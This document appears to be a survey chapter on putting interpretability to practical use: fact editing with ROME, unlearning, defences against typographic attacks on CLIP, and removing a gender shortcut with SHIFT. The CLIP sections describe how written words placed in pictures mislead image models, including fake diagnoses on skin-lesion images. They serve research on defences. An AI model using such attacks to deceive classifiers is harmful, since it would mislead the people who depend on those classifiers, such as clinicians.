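Cutting edges can stop a model from answering "Seattle", but it can't teach the model a different answer. To do that, researchers have to choose which weights to change. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, chose them using causal tracing, a form of activation patching that uses random noise in place of a second prompt. In "The Space Needle is in downtown", for example, they add noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle", which lowers the probability of "Seattle". They then restore the clean activation at one token and one layer, and measure how much of the lost probability returns.

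Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights. Adding noise to the embeddings of the subject's name lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream at layer 15, at the last token of the name, recovered 8.7 of those points. At that token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. They concluded that MLP layers in the middle of the model recall facts about a subject as the model reads its name, and that attention heads later copy the result to the end of the prompt.

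They tested this with an editing method called ROME, for rank-one model editing. It treats the second weight matrix $W$ of an MLP layer as a memory. A key $k_*$, the pattern of neuron activity for "Space Needle", retrieves a value, which the layer adds to the residual stream. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME first uses gradient descent to find a value $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Paris". It then changes the matrix so that the key retrieves this value:

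$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}, \qquad \hat W k_* = v_*$$

$\Lambda$ is proportional to the difference between the new value and the old one. $C$ summarises the keys from a sample of Wikipedia text, and including it minimises interference with the layer's other memories.

On CounterFact, a set of deliberately false facts, nearly every model edited with ROME gave the new answer a higher probability than the original one, and this held for 96.4 per cent of rephrased prompts. For similar subjects that the edit should have left alone, the right answer had the higher probability 75.4 per cent of the time, compared with 78.1 per cent before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer worked as well on the original prompt, but lowered the score on similar subjects to 40.4 per cent. ROME's edits worked best in the middle layers at the last token of the subject, the region that tracing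 had identified.

### Tracing a fact doesn't reveal where to edit it

That agreement was between averages over many facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked whether it held for individual facts. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, and used ROME to edit each fact separately at nine layers. For each fact and layer, they compared the share of the lost probability that tracing restored there with how much the edit raised the probability of the new answer, as a share of the largest possible rise.

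The correlation between the tracing result and edit success was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default for this model, and close to zero at most layers. It should be positive if an edit works best where the fact is stored. The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8 per cent.

These figures exaggerate the contrast somewhat. ROME's average success was above 96 per cent at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. The last layer's poor results probably account for much of the 94.7 per cent. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other kinds of edit, including erasing a fact and strengthening one. Averaged over these combinations, the layer alone explained only 58.5 per cent of the variation, yet tracing never added more than 3.2 points.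 Tracing helped most when the edit forced the model to give the right answer to a noisy prompt, a task of little practical use that the researchers had designed to resemble causal tracing.

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override what other layers contribute. The residual stream is a running sum, so a large enough addition at layer 6 may outweigh a fact that the model adds at layers 16 to 20. Causal tracing finds where information about a fact is present during a run, but an editor needs to know where changing the weights will have the right effect. Tracing was still somewhat useful, because it pointed Meng and colleagues to the last token of the subject's name, where edits work best on average.

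The traced layer can also change with the wording of the prompt. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) reports that causal tracing placed the Eiffel Tower's location at layer 16 for the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", at layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and at layer 20 for a third wording. ROME edits a single layer, so following these results would mean editing a different layer for each wording of the same fact.

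Even the agreement between average tracing and editing results depends on the model. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compared tracing and editing layer by layer in two models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. The correlation was 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream, where edits worked well across a much wider range of layers than tracing had identified.

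### Editing the lookup instead of the answer

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, argue that localisation can help if it selects the right parts of the model. Causal tracing and attribution patching measure effects on the output, so they tend to select parts that turn a recalled fact into an answer. Changing those parts may leave the fact in the model, where a differently worded question can still reach it. Guo and colleagues instead look for the MLP layers that retrieve the fact.

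They used three models with 7 to 9 billion weights and 1,567 athletes from three sports. For each layer, they trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict an athlete's sport from the model's activations. The probes' accuracy rose sharply between layer 2 and layer 7 or 8, so the researchers took the MLP layers in that range to be the ones that perform the lookup. CounterFact's answers are too varied for such probes, so for that dataset they used path patching to find the parts that write the answer directly to the logits, and then the MLP layers that supply those parts.

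Guo and colleagues then fine-tuned only the chosen parts, with a loss that also rewarded the model for keeping other facts and predicting ordinary text. The next table shows the results of trying to make a model forget which athletes play basketball. The first two columns give the share of those athletes for whom the model still chose the right sport.

| Parts updated | Original prompt | Multiple choice | Other athletes, right sport | General knowledge test |
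|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup MLP layers | 0.2% | 11.0% | 99.5% | 61.3% |
| Chosen by causal tracing | 20.1% | 84.9% | 99.8% | 61.1% |
| Chosen by attribution patching | 0.0% | 76.7% | 100.0% | 60.2% |
| Random parts | 95.2% | 82.2% | 98.0% | 61.2% |
| All MLP layers | 0.0% | 27.9% | 99.4% | 60.6% |
| Whole model | 0.0% | 19.6% | 98.5% | 59.5% |

The edit guided by attribution patching looked perfect on the original prompt but failed on more than three quarters of the multiple-choice questions. Editing the lookup layers worked far better. But guessing among the four sports would score 25 per cent, and updating the whole model also brought the score below that. On this task, choosing a good location was only slightly better than not choosing one, though choosing a bad location did a lot of harm.

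Editing the lookup layers had a larger advantage when Guo and colleagues reassigned 16 or 64 individual athletes to the wrong sport. In multiple-choice questions, models edited in those layers gave the new answer over 40 percentage points more often than models edited elsewhere.

They also tested whether the old facts would come back. They retrained each edited model on the true sports of half the reassigned athletes and questioned it about the other half. Up to 63 per cent of the forgotten information returned after edits guided by causal tracing, compared with about 20 per cent after edits to the lookup layers. However, updating the whole model, all the MLP layers or even random parts gave results competitive with editing the lookup layers. On CounterFact, no edited model relearned more than 7 per cent, so the test couldn't distinguish between the methods there. The evidence for editing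 the lookup layers therefore comes mainly from the tests with rephrased questions.

### Planting facts in a known place

When an edit at the located place fails, either the researchers found the wrong place or the place doesn't matter. They can tell which by putting the facts into the network themselves.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, taught two language models facts about invented authors. When teaching the facts to be unlearned later, they updated only a random tenth of the value vectors, the vectors that MLP neurons add to the residual stream. They then ran four unlearning methods on that tenth and, separately, on a different random tenth.

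Editing at the known location gave no advantage. For one method on Llama 3.1 8B, a score that combines forgetting with keeping other facts was 0.619 for edits at the right location and 0.625 for edits at the wrong one. None of the study's 16 comparisons found a statistically significant difference. Random vectors also did better than those selected by three published localisation methods.

Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They planted the personal details of invented people, such as email addresses and phone numbers, in known weights of models with 1 and 7 billion parameters. They used AUC, where 0.5 is chance, to measure whether three existing unlearning methods changed those weights more than the other weights. For email addresses in the smaller model, the best of the three scored 0.515. A simple method that they restricted to the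 correct weights scored 0.915 and made the model forget the addresses more thoroughly.

The researchers next trained the models to answer questions about other people, then counted how many of 100 forgotten people's details the models revealed in 200 attempts each. The method that used the known location was best at preventing leaks of email addresses, but the best ordinary method prevented leaks of numerical details just as well.

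The two studies may be compatible. Training might stop a model from stating a fact by changing weights almost anywhere, while erasing the fact requires changing the weights that store it. Lee and colleagues compared how well the models forgot and retained facts, whereas Boglioni and colleagues also tested whether forgotten details resurfaced. But the method with the known location used a different loss from the methods it was compared with, so its advantage may not come from location alone. To isolate the effect of location, an experiment could run the same method on the weights that store the facts and, separately, on an equal number of other weights, then try to recover the facts. The result might still not hold for ordinary models, whose training doesn't confine a fact to a chosen set of weights.

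### Locations that move during training

Fine-tuning can also change which parts of a model matter. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, tracked circuits in two language models throughout fine-tuning and found that the attention parts changed much more than the MLP parts. A circuit located before fine-tuning may therefore omit parts that the model would come to use during training.

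They compared unlearning that changed only a located circuit with unlearning that changed only the same number of randomly chosen parts. "Forgotten" below is the share of questions the model got wrong afterwards, and "kept" is its accuracy on unrelated science questions.

| Parts updated | Biology facts: forgotten | Biology facts: kept | Repeating sequences: forgotten | Repeating sequences: kept |
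|---|---|---|---|---|
| Located circuit | 73.6% | 45.7% | 95.5% | 36.7% |
| Random parts | 71.6% | 44.1% | 95.2% | 35.9% |
| Whole model | 68.5% | 46.7% | 87.3% | 32.4% |

The located circuit was about two points better than random parts of the network for biology facts, which depend mostly on MLP layers. It was less than one point better for repeating sequences, which depends mostly on attention. Restricting other kinds of fine-tuning to a located circuit gave no clear advantage over random parts either.

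This control matters for interpreting earlier reports of success. *CLUE* (2025), by four of the same researchers, found that unlearning methods that localise first preserve more of a model's general ability than methods that update the whole model. Some of that benefit may come simply from changing fewer weights.

Chen and colleagues got better results on arithmetic when they fine-tuned the whole model, located the circuit in the fine-tuned model, and then used that circuit to guide a fresh run from the original model. This supports their explanation, but the method isn't practical because it requires the full training run that localisation was supposed to avoid.

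### What makes a location useful

*Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of practical uses of interpretability, presents localisation as the first step towards improving a model. The results on editing facts support this only when the search measures what the intervention needs. Targeted edge ablation meets this condition because its search tests the same cuts that the finished model will use. The equivalent for ROME is to try the edit at several layers and keep the best, which is more reliable than choosing a layer from a causal trace.

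Permanent removal is harder because researchers have to find the weights that store the information as well as the activations that carry it. *Where Identity Lives* (2026), which studies how to make image-and-text models forget particular people, therefore combines causal tracing with tests on the weights themselves, including transplanting them. *Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026) considers evidence about location, among other factors, when choosing which weights to update, and allows that choice to change later.

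A location found by any method has been shown to be useful only if intervening there works better than the same intervention on a random set of parts of the same size and on the whole model. The lookup layers that Guo and colleagues found pass this test for rephrased questions about reassigned athletes. No located set of weights in an ordinarily trained model has clearly passed it for resistance to relearning.

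## Written words that mislead an image model

Permanently removing a fact requires changing the weights that store it, but other failures can be fixed just by stopping information from reaching the output. CLIP, an image model that can read text, has a failure of this kind.

CLIP, which OpenAI announced in early 2021, has two networks, one for images and one for text. Each turns its input into a list of numbers called an embedding. Training on captioned pictures brings the embeddings of matching pictures and captions closer together. To classify a picture, a user supplies the possible labels, and CLIP picks the one whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the picture's. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two embeddings and is 1 when they point the same way.

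The same training teaches CLIP to read words in pictures. OpenAI found a neuron that responds both to piggy banks and to the string "$$$", and made CLIP classify a dog as a piggy bank by forcing this neuron to fire. It called such tricks typographic attacks and noted that they need "no more technology than pen and paper". *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP* (2022) gives an example in which attaching a sheet of paper that reads "iPad" to an apple shifts the prediction towards the written word.

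Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) measured how common the failure is in *SCAM*. They photographed 1,162 scenes of an object next to a sticky note with an unrelated word on it, then asked each model to choose between the object and the word. When the note next to a clock read "taxi", one model gave the clock a 12.4 per cent chance of being a clock. Across 99 models of CLIP's general type, the notes lowered accuracy by an average of 26 percentage points. The accuracy of one of OpenAI's CLIP models fell from 99 to 34 per cent. Results varied widely among larger systems that answer questions about pictures. GPT-4o lost 2.7 points, Claude Sonnet 4 lost 8.2, and a small LLaVA model, which uses CLIP to process images, lost 39. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) studies the same attack on household robots.

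### Finding the heads that carry text

CLIP's image network is often a vision transformer. It processes the patches of the picture and an extra position called the class token, whose final state becomes the picture's embedding. Only attention heads can move information about a written word from the patches to the class token.

Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Dyslexify*, looked for the heads that do this in five models from OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP. They wrote the name of a wrong class at a random place on photographs from 100 ImageNet classes. At every layer they then trained two linear probes on the class token, one to predict the object and one to predict the written word. Information about the object built up gradually. The written word was hard to predict in the early layers, but accuracy rose sharply in the second half of the network and exceeded 99 per cent at the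 last layer. Attention layers raised the probes' accuracy, while MLP layers tended to lower it.

A probe can find information that the model doesn't use, so these results only narrowed the search. Hufe and colleagues next scored every head by how much of the class token's attention to the picture falls on text. For head $i$ in layer $\ell$, the score is

$$T_{i,\ell} = \sum_{x} \frac{\sum_{t \in \text{text}} A_{i,\ell,t}(x)}{\sum_{t} A_{i,\ell,t}(x)}$$

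where $A_{i,\ell,t}(x)$ is the attention that the class token gives to patch $t$ of picture $x$. Both inner sums leave out the attention that the class token gives to itself. Suppose a head gives 0.40 to the class token, 0.45 to patches with text and 0.15 to the rest. This picture then adds 0.45 / 0.60, or 0.75, to the head's score.

The researchers calculated the scores on 10,000 photographs with text added at the bottom. In the smallest model, a few heads scored more than two standard deviations above the average, all in the second half of the network, and the probe's accuracy on written words began to climb only after them. A head that always attends to the bottom of a picture would also score well, so the score can't identify text-reading heads alone. The next step tests what each head does:

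1. Rank all the heads by their scores.
2. Take the next head on the list and ablate it together with the heads already in the circuit. Ablation here sets a head's output to zero at the class token and leaves it alone everywhere else.
3. If accuracy on attacked pictures doesn't rise, skip the head. Stop after ten skips in a row.
4. If accuracy does rise, check ordinary pictures. Stop if accuracy there is at least one percentage point below the original model's. Otherwise add the head to the circuit and return to step 2.

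Unlike ACDC's threshold, the one-point tolerance limits the total damage on these pictures. The circuits contained between 4.5 and 10.1 per cent of the heads.

| Model, smallest to largest | Heads ablated | Real attacks (RTA-100) | Synthetic attacks (ImageNet-100) | Ordinary pictures (ImageNet-100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 8 of 144 | 56.3 → 68.3% | 46.9 → 66.8% | 74.4 → 75.0% |
| ViT-L | 29 of 288 | 54.4 → 71.0% | 51.9 → 72.2% | 79.8 → 79.5% |
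| ViT-H | 24 of 384 | 53.1 → 68.3% | 54.1 → 75.3% | 83.7 → 83.4% |
| ViT-G | 29 of 480 | 50.0 → 62.0% | 46.7 → 68.8% | 83.2 → 82.6% |
| ViT-bigG | 26 of 576 | 61.0 → 72.9% | 61.9 → 78.6% | 85.1 → 84.7% |

The gains ranged from 9 to 31 points on three sets of real attacks and from 3 to 29 points on synthetic attacks, which included pictures of food and aircraft that the search had not used. On ordinary pictures, the largest losses were 1.7 points on aircraft and 1.2 on food, both in ViT-L. These heads form an error circuit in the sense used earlier.

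Hufe and colleagues also tested a simple alternative to ablation as a defence, running a text detector on each picture and blurring whatever it found. On the synthetic ImageNet attacks, blurring did better than ablation in all five models, by 1.7 to 10.8 points, and it changed accuracy on ordinary pictures by less than 0.3 points. But blurring has to process every new picture, whereas ablation changes the model once. Blurring also doesn't show how CLIP makes the mistake.

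### Attacks on a skin-lesion classifier

Hufe and colleagues also tested WhyLesionCLIP, a medical model built on ViT-L that classifies skin lesions. Writing a misleading diagnosis on the picture can make the model label a malignant lesion benign. They chose new heads to ablate using the ISIC2019 collection, then tested the ablated model on it and three other collections.

| Collection | Original, ordinary pictures | Original, attacked | Ablated, ordinary pictures | Ablated, attacked |
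|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISIC2019 | 77.8% | 55.2% | 77.5% | 70.9% |
| Melanoma | 84.1% | 62.1% | 84.4% | 81.4% |
| BCN20k | 32.0% | 19.7% | 32.5% | 26.5% |
| HAM10k | 35.7% | 19.5% | 40.2% | 24.4% |

Ablation undid nearly all of the damage on the melanoma pictures but less than a third on HAM10k, where the model was not accurate to begin with. The attacks were synthetic, so these results show a weakness in the model but not how often misleading text appears on real clinical photographs.

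### Moving attention instead of deleting a head

Zeroing a head removes everything it contributes to the class token. If accuracy under attack then rises, the head mattered, but its harmful contribution needn't have been text from the picture. Hufe and colleagues therefore ran a second test that leaves the heads working and changes only where they get their information. In every head of the circuit, they set the class token's attention to itself to a chosen value α and rescaled its attention to the patches to fill the remainder:

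$$A^{\alpha} = \left[\alpha,\; (1-\alpha)\,\frac{A^{*}}{\lVert A^{*} \rVert}\right]$$

Here $A^{*}$ is the original attention to the patches and $\lVert A^{*} \rVert$ is its total. Suppose only two patches receive attention. If they get 0.10 and 0.30 when α is 0.6, they get 0.15 and 0.45 when α is 0.4. The ratio between patches stays the same.

Raising α made the attacks less effective, and lowering it made them more effective. Ablation can only test the first of these effects. Lowering α makes the heads attend more to the image patches, so the second effect is good evidence that the error passes through these heads from the patches to the class token. However, α changes attention to all patches together, so the test doesn't isolate the patches with text. The evidence that those patches are responsible comes from the attention scores.

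One head in ViT-B seems to shift its attention by itself, towards the patches when a picture contains text and towards the class token otherwise. Because the head is nearly idle on most pictures, it needs ablating only on those where it is active. Its attention alone separated attacked pictures from ordinary ones with an AUC of 0.887. Some ordinary pictures also produced high values, and Hufe and colleagues found watermarks and copyright tags in them.

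### A separate dictionary for each head

Attention shows where a head gets its information, but not what it passes on. For example, a head may attend to a patch with text but copy the colour of the sign rather than the word. In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, Liu, Ye and colleagues at the University of Virginia (2026) therefore examine what the heads output. They also wanted to avoid the correctly labelled pictures that Dyslexify needs to decide which heads to keep.

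They train a sparse transcoder on each attention layer in the last fifth of the network. Each transcoder has a separate encoder for each head, so every feature belongs to exactly one head, whereas an ordinary transcoder could build one feature from the outputs of several. A shared decoder combines the features to predict the layer's output. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) had already used learned features to defend against typographic attacks, but did not trace them to particular heads.

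Two scores then pick out the heads that carry text. The clarity score of a feature $c$ measures how similar the pictures that activate it most strongly are to one another:

$$\text{CS}(c) = \frac{1}{N(N-1)} \sum_{i \neq j} \cos(e_i, e_j)$$

where $e_1, \dots, e_N$ are CLIP's embeddings of those pictures. A feature for Siamese cats has a high score because its pictures all show cats. A feature for text has a low one because it responds to a product label, a book cover and a watermark on otherwise unrelated pictures. Liu and colleagues average the scores of each head's features and select heads more than one standard deviation below their layer's average. This needs only unlabelled pictures.

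The text attribution score uses pictures with a strip of text added along one edge, so the researchers know which patches contain text. If patch $j$ has attention $a_j$ and contributes $g_j$ to the feature per unit of attention, the feature's total is $b = \sum_j a_j g_j$. Slightly raising the attention score of patch $j$ then changes the feature at the rate

$$a_j\,(g_j - b)$$

Suppose a text patch has an attention of 0.4 and a contribution of 4, an object patch has 0.4 and 3, and a background patch has 0.2 and 0. Then $b$ is 2.8 and the three rates are 0.48, 0.08 and −0.56. The method sets negative rates to 0 and averages the rates separately for text patches (0.48) and other patches (0.04). The normalised score is 0.48 / (0.48 + 0.04), or 0.92, so this feature depends mainly on text. The method then selects heads with unusually high averages for their layer, using a cut-off that the researchers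 tune on a small set of attacked pictures.

The pictures used for the clarity score must be chosen with care. When Liu and colleagues added words from a list of only five to the pictures, the score's ability to rank heads in ViT-H by their real effect fell to zero. The weakness under study had affected the score, because CLIP gives similar embeddings to pictures with the same word on them. As a result, text features looked as coherent as features for cats. Using a model trained without language to compare the pictures solved the problem.

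### Permanent and conditional suppression

In the selected heads, Liu and colleagues set the class token's attention to itself to 1, so that nothing from the patches reaches it through those heads. They do this either on every picture or only when a gate allows it. The gate measures the size $\varphi_i(x)$ of head $i$'s contribution to the class token on picture $x$ and suppresses the head if

$$\frac{\varphi_i(x) - \mu_i}{\sigma_i} > \theta$$

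where $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the mean and standard deviation of that size on pictures without text. If the mean is 10, the standard deviation 2 and θ is 1, the gate suppresses the head whenever its contribution exceeds 12.

The table gives accuracy averaged over five models. The Disentangling and PAINT sets contain fewer than 200 photographs each. For the synthetic set, an image editor added words to 5,000 ImageNet pictures in forms such as neon signs, billboards and watermarks.

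| Method | Ordinary pictures | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT | Synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5% | 55.1% | 45.6% | 55.1% | 57.7% |
| Dyslexify, as first reported | 81.0% | 68.5% | 70.7% | 72.2% | – |
| Dyslexify, rerun | 81.3% | 66.1% | 63.7% | 70.9% | 71.4% |
| Clarity score, permanent | 80.5% | 69.9% | 82.4% | 70.9% | 75.3% |
| Clarity score, gated | 81.4% | 67.7% | 76.8% | 68.4% | 74.8% |
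| Text attribution, permanent | 81.1% | 70.8% | 75.8% | 71.6% | 76.7% |
| Text attribution, gated | 81.2% | 69.4% | 73.0% | 70.5% | 76.2% |

Permanently suppressing the heads that the clarity score selected in ViT-H produced the largest gain, 46.9 points on Disentangling. With the gate, the gain was 38.1 points. The new method is clearly ahead of Dyslexify's original figures only on Disentangling, and is slightly behind on PAINT.

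Permanently suppressing heads chosen by the clarity score lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures by 1.0 point on average, but by 3.3 points in ViT-bigG. The gate reduced that loss to 0.4 points and raised accuracy on the synthetic attacks from 75.2 to 76.9 per cent. Some of the suppressed heads were probably helping to recognise objects in pictures without text. Suppressing heads chosen by text attribution lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures by only 0.4 points, so the gate can recover little there, and it reduces accuracy under attack by 0.5 to 2.8 points. The gate is therefore most useful when the selected heads include some that do other work.

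The gate also intervenes more often than its description suggests. Liu and colleagues chose θ separately for each model, and the best value for several was 0.25. If a head's contributions on ordinary pictures followed a bell curve, the gate would suppress the head on about 40 per cent of those pictures at that threshold. They chose θ by measuring accuracy on labelled attacked pictures, so only the permanent version with the clarity score needs no labels.

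The heads outperform random parts of the model, a test that many located circuits fail. For each model, Liu and colleagues suppressed 20 random sets of late heads, each the same size as the set selected by the clarity score. On average, the random sets changed accuracy under attack by −5.1 to +7.9 points and lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures by 3.9 to 11.6 points. The selected heads beat even the best random set in every model, though by only 0.2 points in ViT-bigG.

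The need for the dictionaries is less clear. In *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) calculated text attribution for random directions in each head's output instead of learned features. The gains were similar, and finding the heads took less than a minute per model. The dictionaries' main advantage is making the clarity score possible. That score ranked heads much less accurately when one dictionary covered all the heads in a layer.

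Żukowska and colleagues suppress less than a whole attention head. They locate the edges that carry a typographic attack and estimate the direction in which attacked and clean activations differ. When the model runs, they subtract each activation's component along this direction, but only if that component is positive.

### What a model loses when it can't read

Hufe and colleagues tested how well their ablated models could identify printed words from a short list of candidates. Accuracy fell from 55.5 to 25.0 per cent in ViT-B and from 74.8 to 54.5 per cent in ViT-bigG. A user could no longer rely on such a model to find a photograph by the name on a shop front, or to tell apart two medicine bottles that differ only in their labels. Ablation may also slightly reduce accuracy on ordinary classification. Aircraft often carry an airline's name or a type marking, which might explain part of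 ViT-L's drop in accuracy on aircraft, although nobody has tested this. Hufe and colleagues recommend the ablated models only where the danger from misleading text outweighs the value of reading.

The gate doesn't solve this problem, because a true label on a bottle can trigger it just as a false one can. It does prevent unnecessary interference with images that contain no text, such as a plain picture of a cat. Liu and colleagues did not measure how much their method reduces the model's ability to read. They found that using scrambled letters instead of real words identified almost the same heads in ViT-B, which suggests that the heads respond more to the look of writing than to its meaning.

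Larger systems that combine an image network with a language model often use the image patches directly, so text in the picture can still affect them when the class token is blocked. Liu and colleagues instead zeroed the selected heads' whole output in three families of such systems. Accuracy on attacked pictures rose by about one to three points in Gemma 3 and Qwen3-VL and hardly changed in InternVL3.5. In one Gemma model, zeroing random heads worked as well except on the hardest questions.

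Users of closed models can't reach the heads, so *QuISE* (Lu, Yin and Huang, 2026) edits the picture instead. It makes two edited copies, replacing text that might affect the answer with words unrelated to both the question and the picture, and using different words in each copy. If the model gives the same answer to both copies, the method accepts that answer. Otherwise, it keeps the answer to the original picture. For example, if the question asks for the price on a menu, the model should give different or unusable answers once the price has been replaced, so the method keeps the original answer. Across four models, the method corrected 68 to 75 per cent of the errors caused by attacks and spoiled about 1 per cent of the correct answers. But when the question is about the writing itself, the method keeps the original answer even if the writing is false.

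## A profession classifier that relies on gender

Researchers had to know that written words were the problem before they could find the heads that make CLIP misread pictures. A shortcut is harder to notice when it gives the right answer on all the available data. *ShortcutProbe* (Zheng, Ye and Zhang, 2025) cites models that predicted pneumonia from metal tokens in chest X-rays. The tokens varied between hospitals, so if all the sick patients in a dataset came from one hospital, accuracy on that dataset would not reveal the mistake. Marks and colleagues used their sparse feature circuits to find and remove a shortcut of this kind.

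### Training data that hide the shortcut

Bias in Bios is a collection of about 400,000 short biographies, each labelled with one of 28 professions and a gender. Marks and colleagues drew two sets from the biographies of professors and nurses. The ambiguous set contains only male professors and female nurses, so a classifier can get every answer right from gender alone. The balanced set has equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

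Each classifier is a language model, either Pythia-70M or Gemma 2 2B, with a linear layer on top that chooses between the two professions. In Pythia, the linear layer's input is the layer 4 activations, averaged over all the tokens in the biography. Marks and colleagues trained only the linear layer, using the ambiguous set.

On the balanced set, the Pythia classifier chose the right profession 61.9 per cent of the time. Its answers matched gender ("professor" for a man, "nurse" for a woman) 87.4 per cent of the time. Because the four groups are equally large, it follows that the classifier was right about 99 per cent of the time on male professors and female nurses, and about 25 per cent of the time on female professors and male nurses. The gap between those two accuracies is $2G - 1$, where $G$ is the share of answers that match gender. Here the gap is 75 percentage points, and it would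 be zero if $G$ were 50 per cent.

### Building a circuit from features

Marks and colleagues use sparse autoencoders to rewrite each activation $x$ as

$$x = \sum_i f_i(x)\,v_i + b + \epsilon(x)$$

where $v_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $f_i(x)$ is how active the feature is, $b$ is a constant and $\epsilon(x)$ is the error term. The sum equals the original activation exactly, so putting it into the model changes nothing. But each feature is now a node that researchers can ablate separately, and so is the error term. Keeping the error term means that the circuit loses no information, although nobody can read that part of it.

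The next step is to estimate how much each node matters. For a node $a$ and a biography $x$, the effect is

$$\text{IE}(a; x) = m(x \mid a = 0) - m(x)$$

where $m$ is the classifier's loss, the negative log-probability of the correct profession. A positive effect means that ablating the node would raise the loss. Marks and colleagues estimate these effects with integrated gradients, as EAP-IG does for edges. They add up each feature's effects over the tokens of a biography, average over biographies and keep the nodes whose effects are largest in absolute value. They choose edges in a similar way.

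Marks and colleagues found circuits for matching verbs to subjects. In a phrase such as "The girl that the teacher sees", some features detect that "girl" is singular and promote singular verbs. Others detect where the clause about the teacher starts and ends, and help carry the information that "girl" is singular past it. The researchers limited the circuits to 86 nodes in Pythia and 223 in Gemma to keep them small enough to read. Both had a faithfulness of only 0.21, even though the test left out the first third of each circuit, so they account for about a fifth of the behaviour.

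### Removing what a person judges irrelevant

The biography experiment introduced a procedure called SHIFT, short for Spurious Human-interpretable Feature Trimming.

1. Find the circuit behind the classifier's correct answers on the ambiguous set.
2. Have a person read each feature, by looking at the texts that activate it most and the words it makes more likely, and decide whether it is relevant to the task.
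3. Set the irrelevant features to zero.
4. Optionally, retrain the linear layer on the same ambiguous set with those features still ablated.

Step 2 supplies information missing from the ambiguous set. A feature for "she" and a feature for hospital work both help the classifier on that set, so their effects can't show which one is the shortcut. Marks and colleagues judged 55 of the 67 features in the Pythia circuit irrelevant, and 43 of the 46 in the Gemma circuit. Many of these irrelevant features promoted language associated with women.

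The table gives percentages on the balanced set. "Gender" is the share of answers that match gender, ideally 50, and "worst" is the lowest accuracy among the four groups.

| Method | Pythia: profession | Pythia: gender | Pythia: worst | Gemma: profession | Gemma: gender | Gemma: worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 | 67.7 | 81.9 | 18.2 |
| Random features ablated | 61.8 | 87.5 | 24.4 | 67.3 | 82.3 | 18.0 |
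| Concept bottleneck | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 | 90.2 | 50.1 | 86.7 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 51.5 | 50.0 |
| SHIFT, retrained | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 | 95.0 | 52.4 | 92.9 |
| Neurons chosen with balanced labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 | 65.1 | 84.3 | 5.6 |
| Features chosen with balanced labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 | 80.8 | 53.7 | 56.7 |
| Trained on the balanced set | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 | 95.0 | 50.6 | 93.1 |

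In Pythia, SHIFT reduced the 75-point gap to 8 points, and retraining reduced it to 4. The retrained classifiers did about as well as ones trained on balanced data, although their own training data still contained only male professors and female nurses.

Ablation alone worked less well in Gemma. The gender gap almost closed, but accuracy for one group was still 50 per cent. The three Gemma figures together imply that this group was either female professors or male nurses, and that accuracy for the other was about 99 per cent. The ablated classifier therefore predicted one profession too often, and retraining the linear layer corrected this.

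The concept bottleneck, a rival method, gives the classifier only the similarity between the model's representation and each concept in a list. In Gemma, it beat SHIFT without retraining but did not beat SHIFT with retraining.

Marks and colleagues gave up on using neurons in SHIFT because they could interpret almost none of them. Even when they used the balanced labels to choose which neurons to ablate, the results were poor, since the neurons that carried gender also helped to identify the profession. However, they counted any single coordinate of an activation as a neuron. Arora and colleagues later found small circuits using the values inside MLP layers, so this comparison doesn't rule out SHIFT with those neurons.

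The ablated features come close to being an error circuit. Removing them from Pythia raised accuracy on female professors and male nurses from about 25 to 85 per cent, while accuracy on the other two groups fell from 99 to 93 per cent. But SHIFT ablates a list of features without using the edges between them, so its success is stronger evidence for the features than for the circuit that connects them.

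### Deleting "she" works too

The post *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* argues that the task is too easy to show much about SHIFT. Of the 55 features ablated in Pythia, 10 come from the embeddings, which represent each token without its context. Ablating only those 10 gave 85.6 per cent accuracy, and 72.3 per cent on the worst group. Ablating only the other 45 gave 84 per cent, and 58.5 per cent on the worst group.

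Autoencoders weren't necessary. Deleting pronouns and gendered titles from the biographies and training a linear classifier on layer 1 gave 93.7 per cent accuracy, with 89.2 per cent on the worst group. At layer 4, which Marks and colleagues used, deletion gave only 86.5 per cent, so SHIFT with retraining still does better there. With another model, a classifier using only the averaged token embeddings reached 92.7 per cent after the same deletion.

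The dataset makes such a result likely. Its gender labels come from pronouns, as *Model-Agnostic Gender Bias Control for Text-to-Image Generation via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) explains, so particular words reveal the shortcut. The wording of the biographies also makes professions easy to tell apart. In experiments on pairs of professions, *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) had to flip a quarter of the training labels to make gender a competitive cue.

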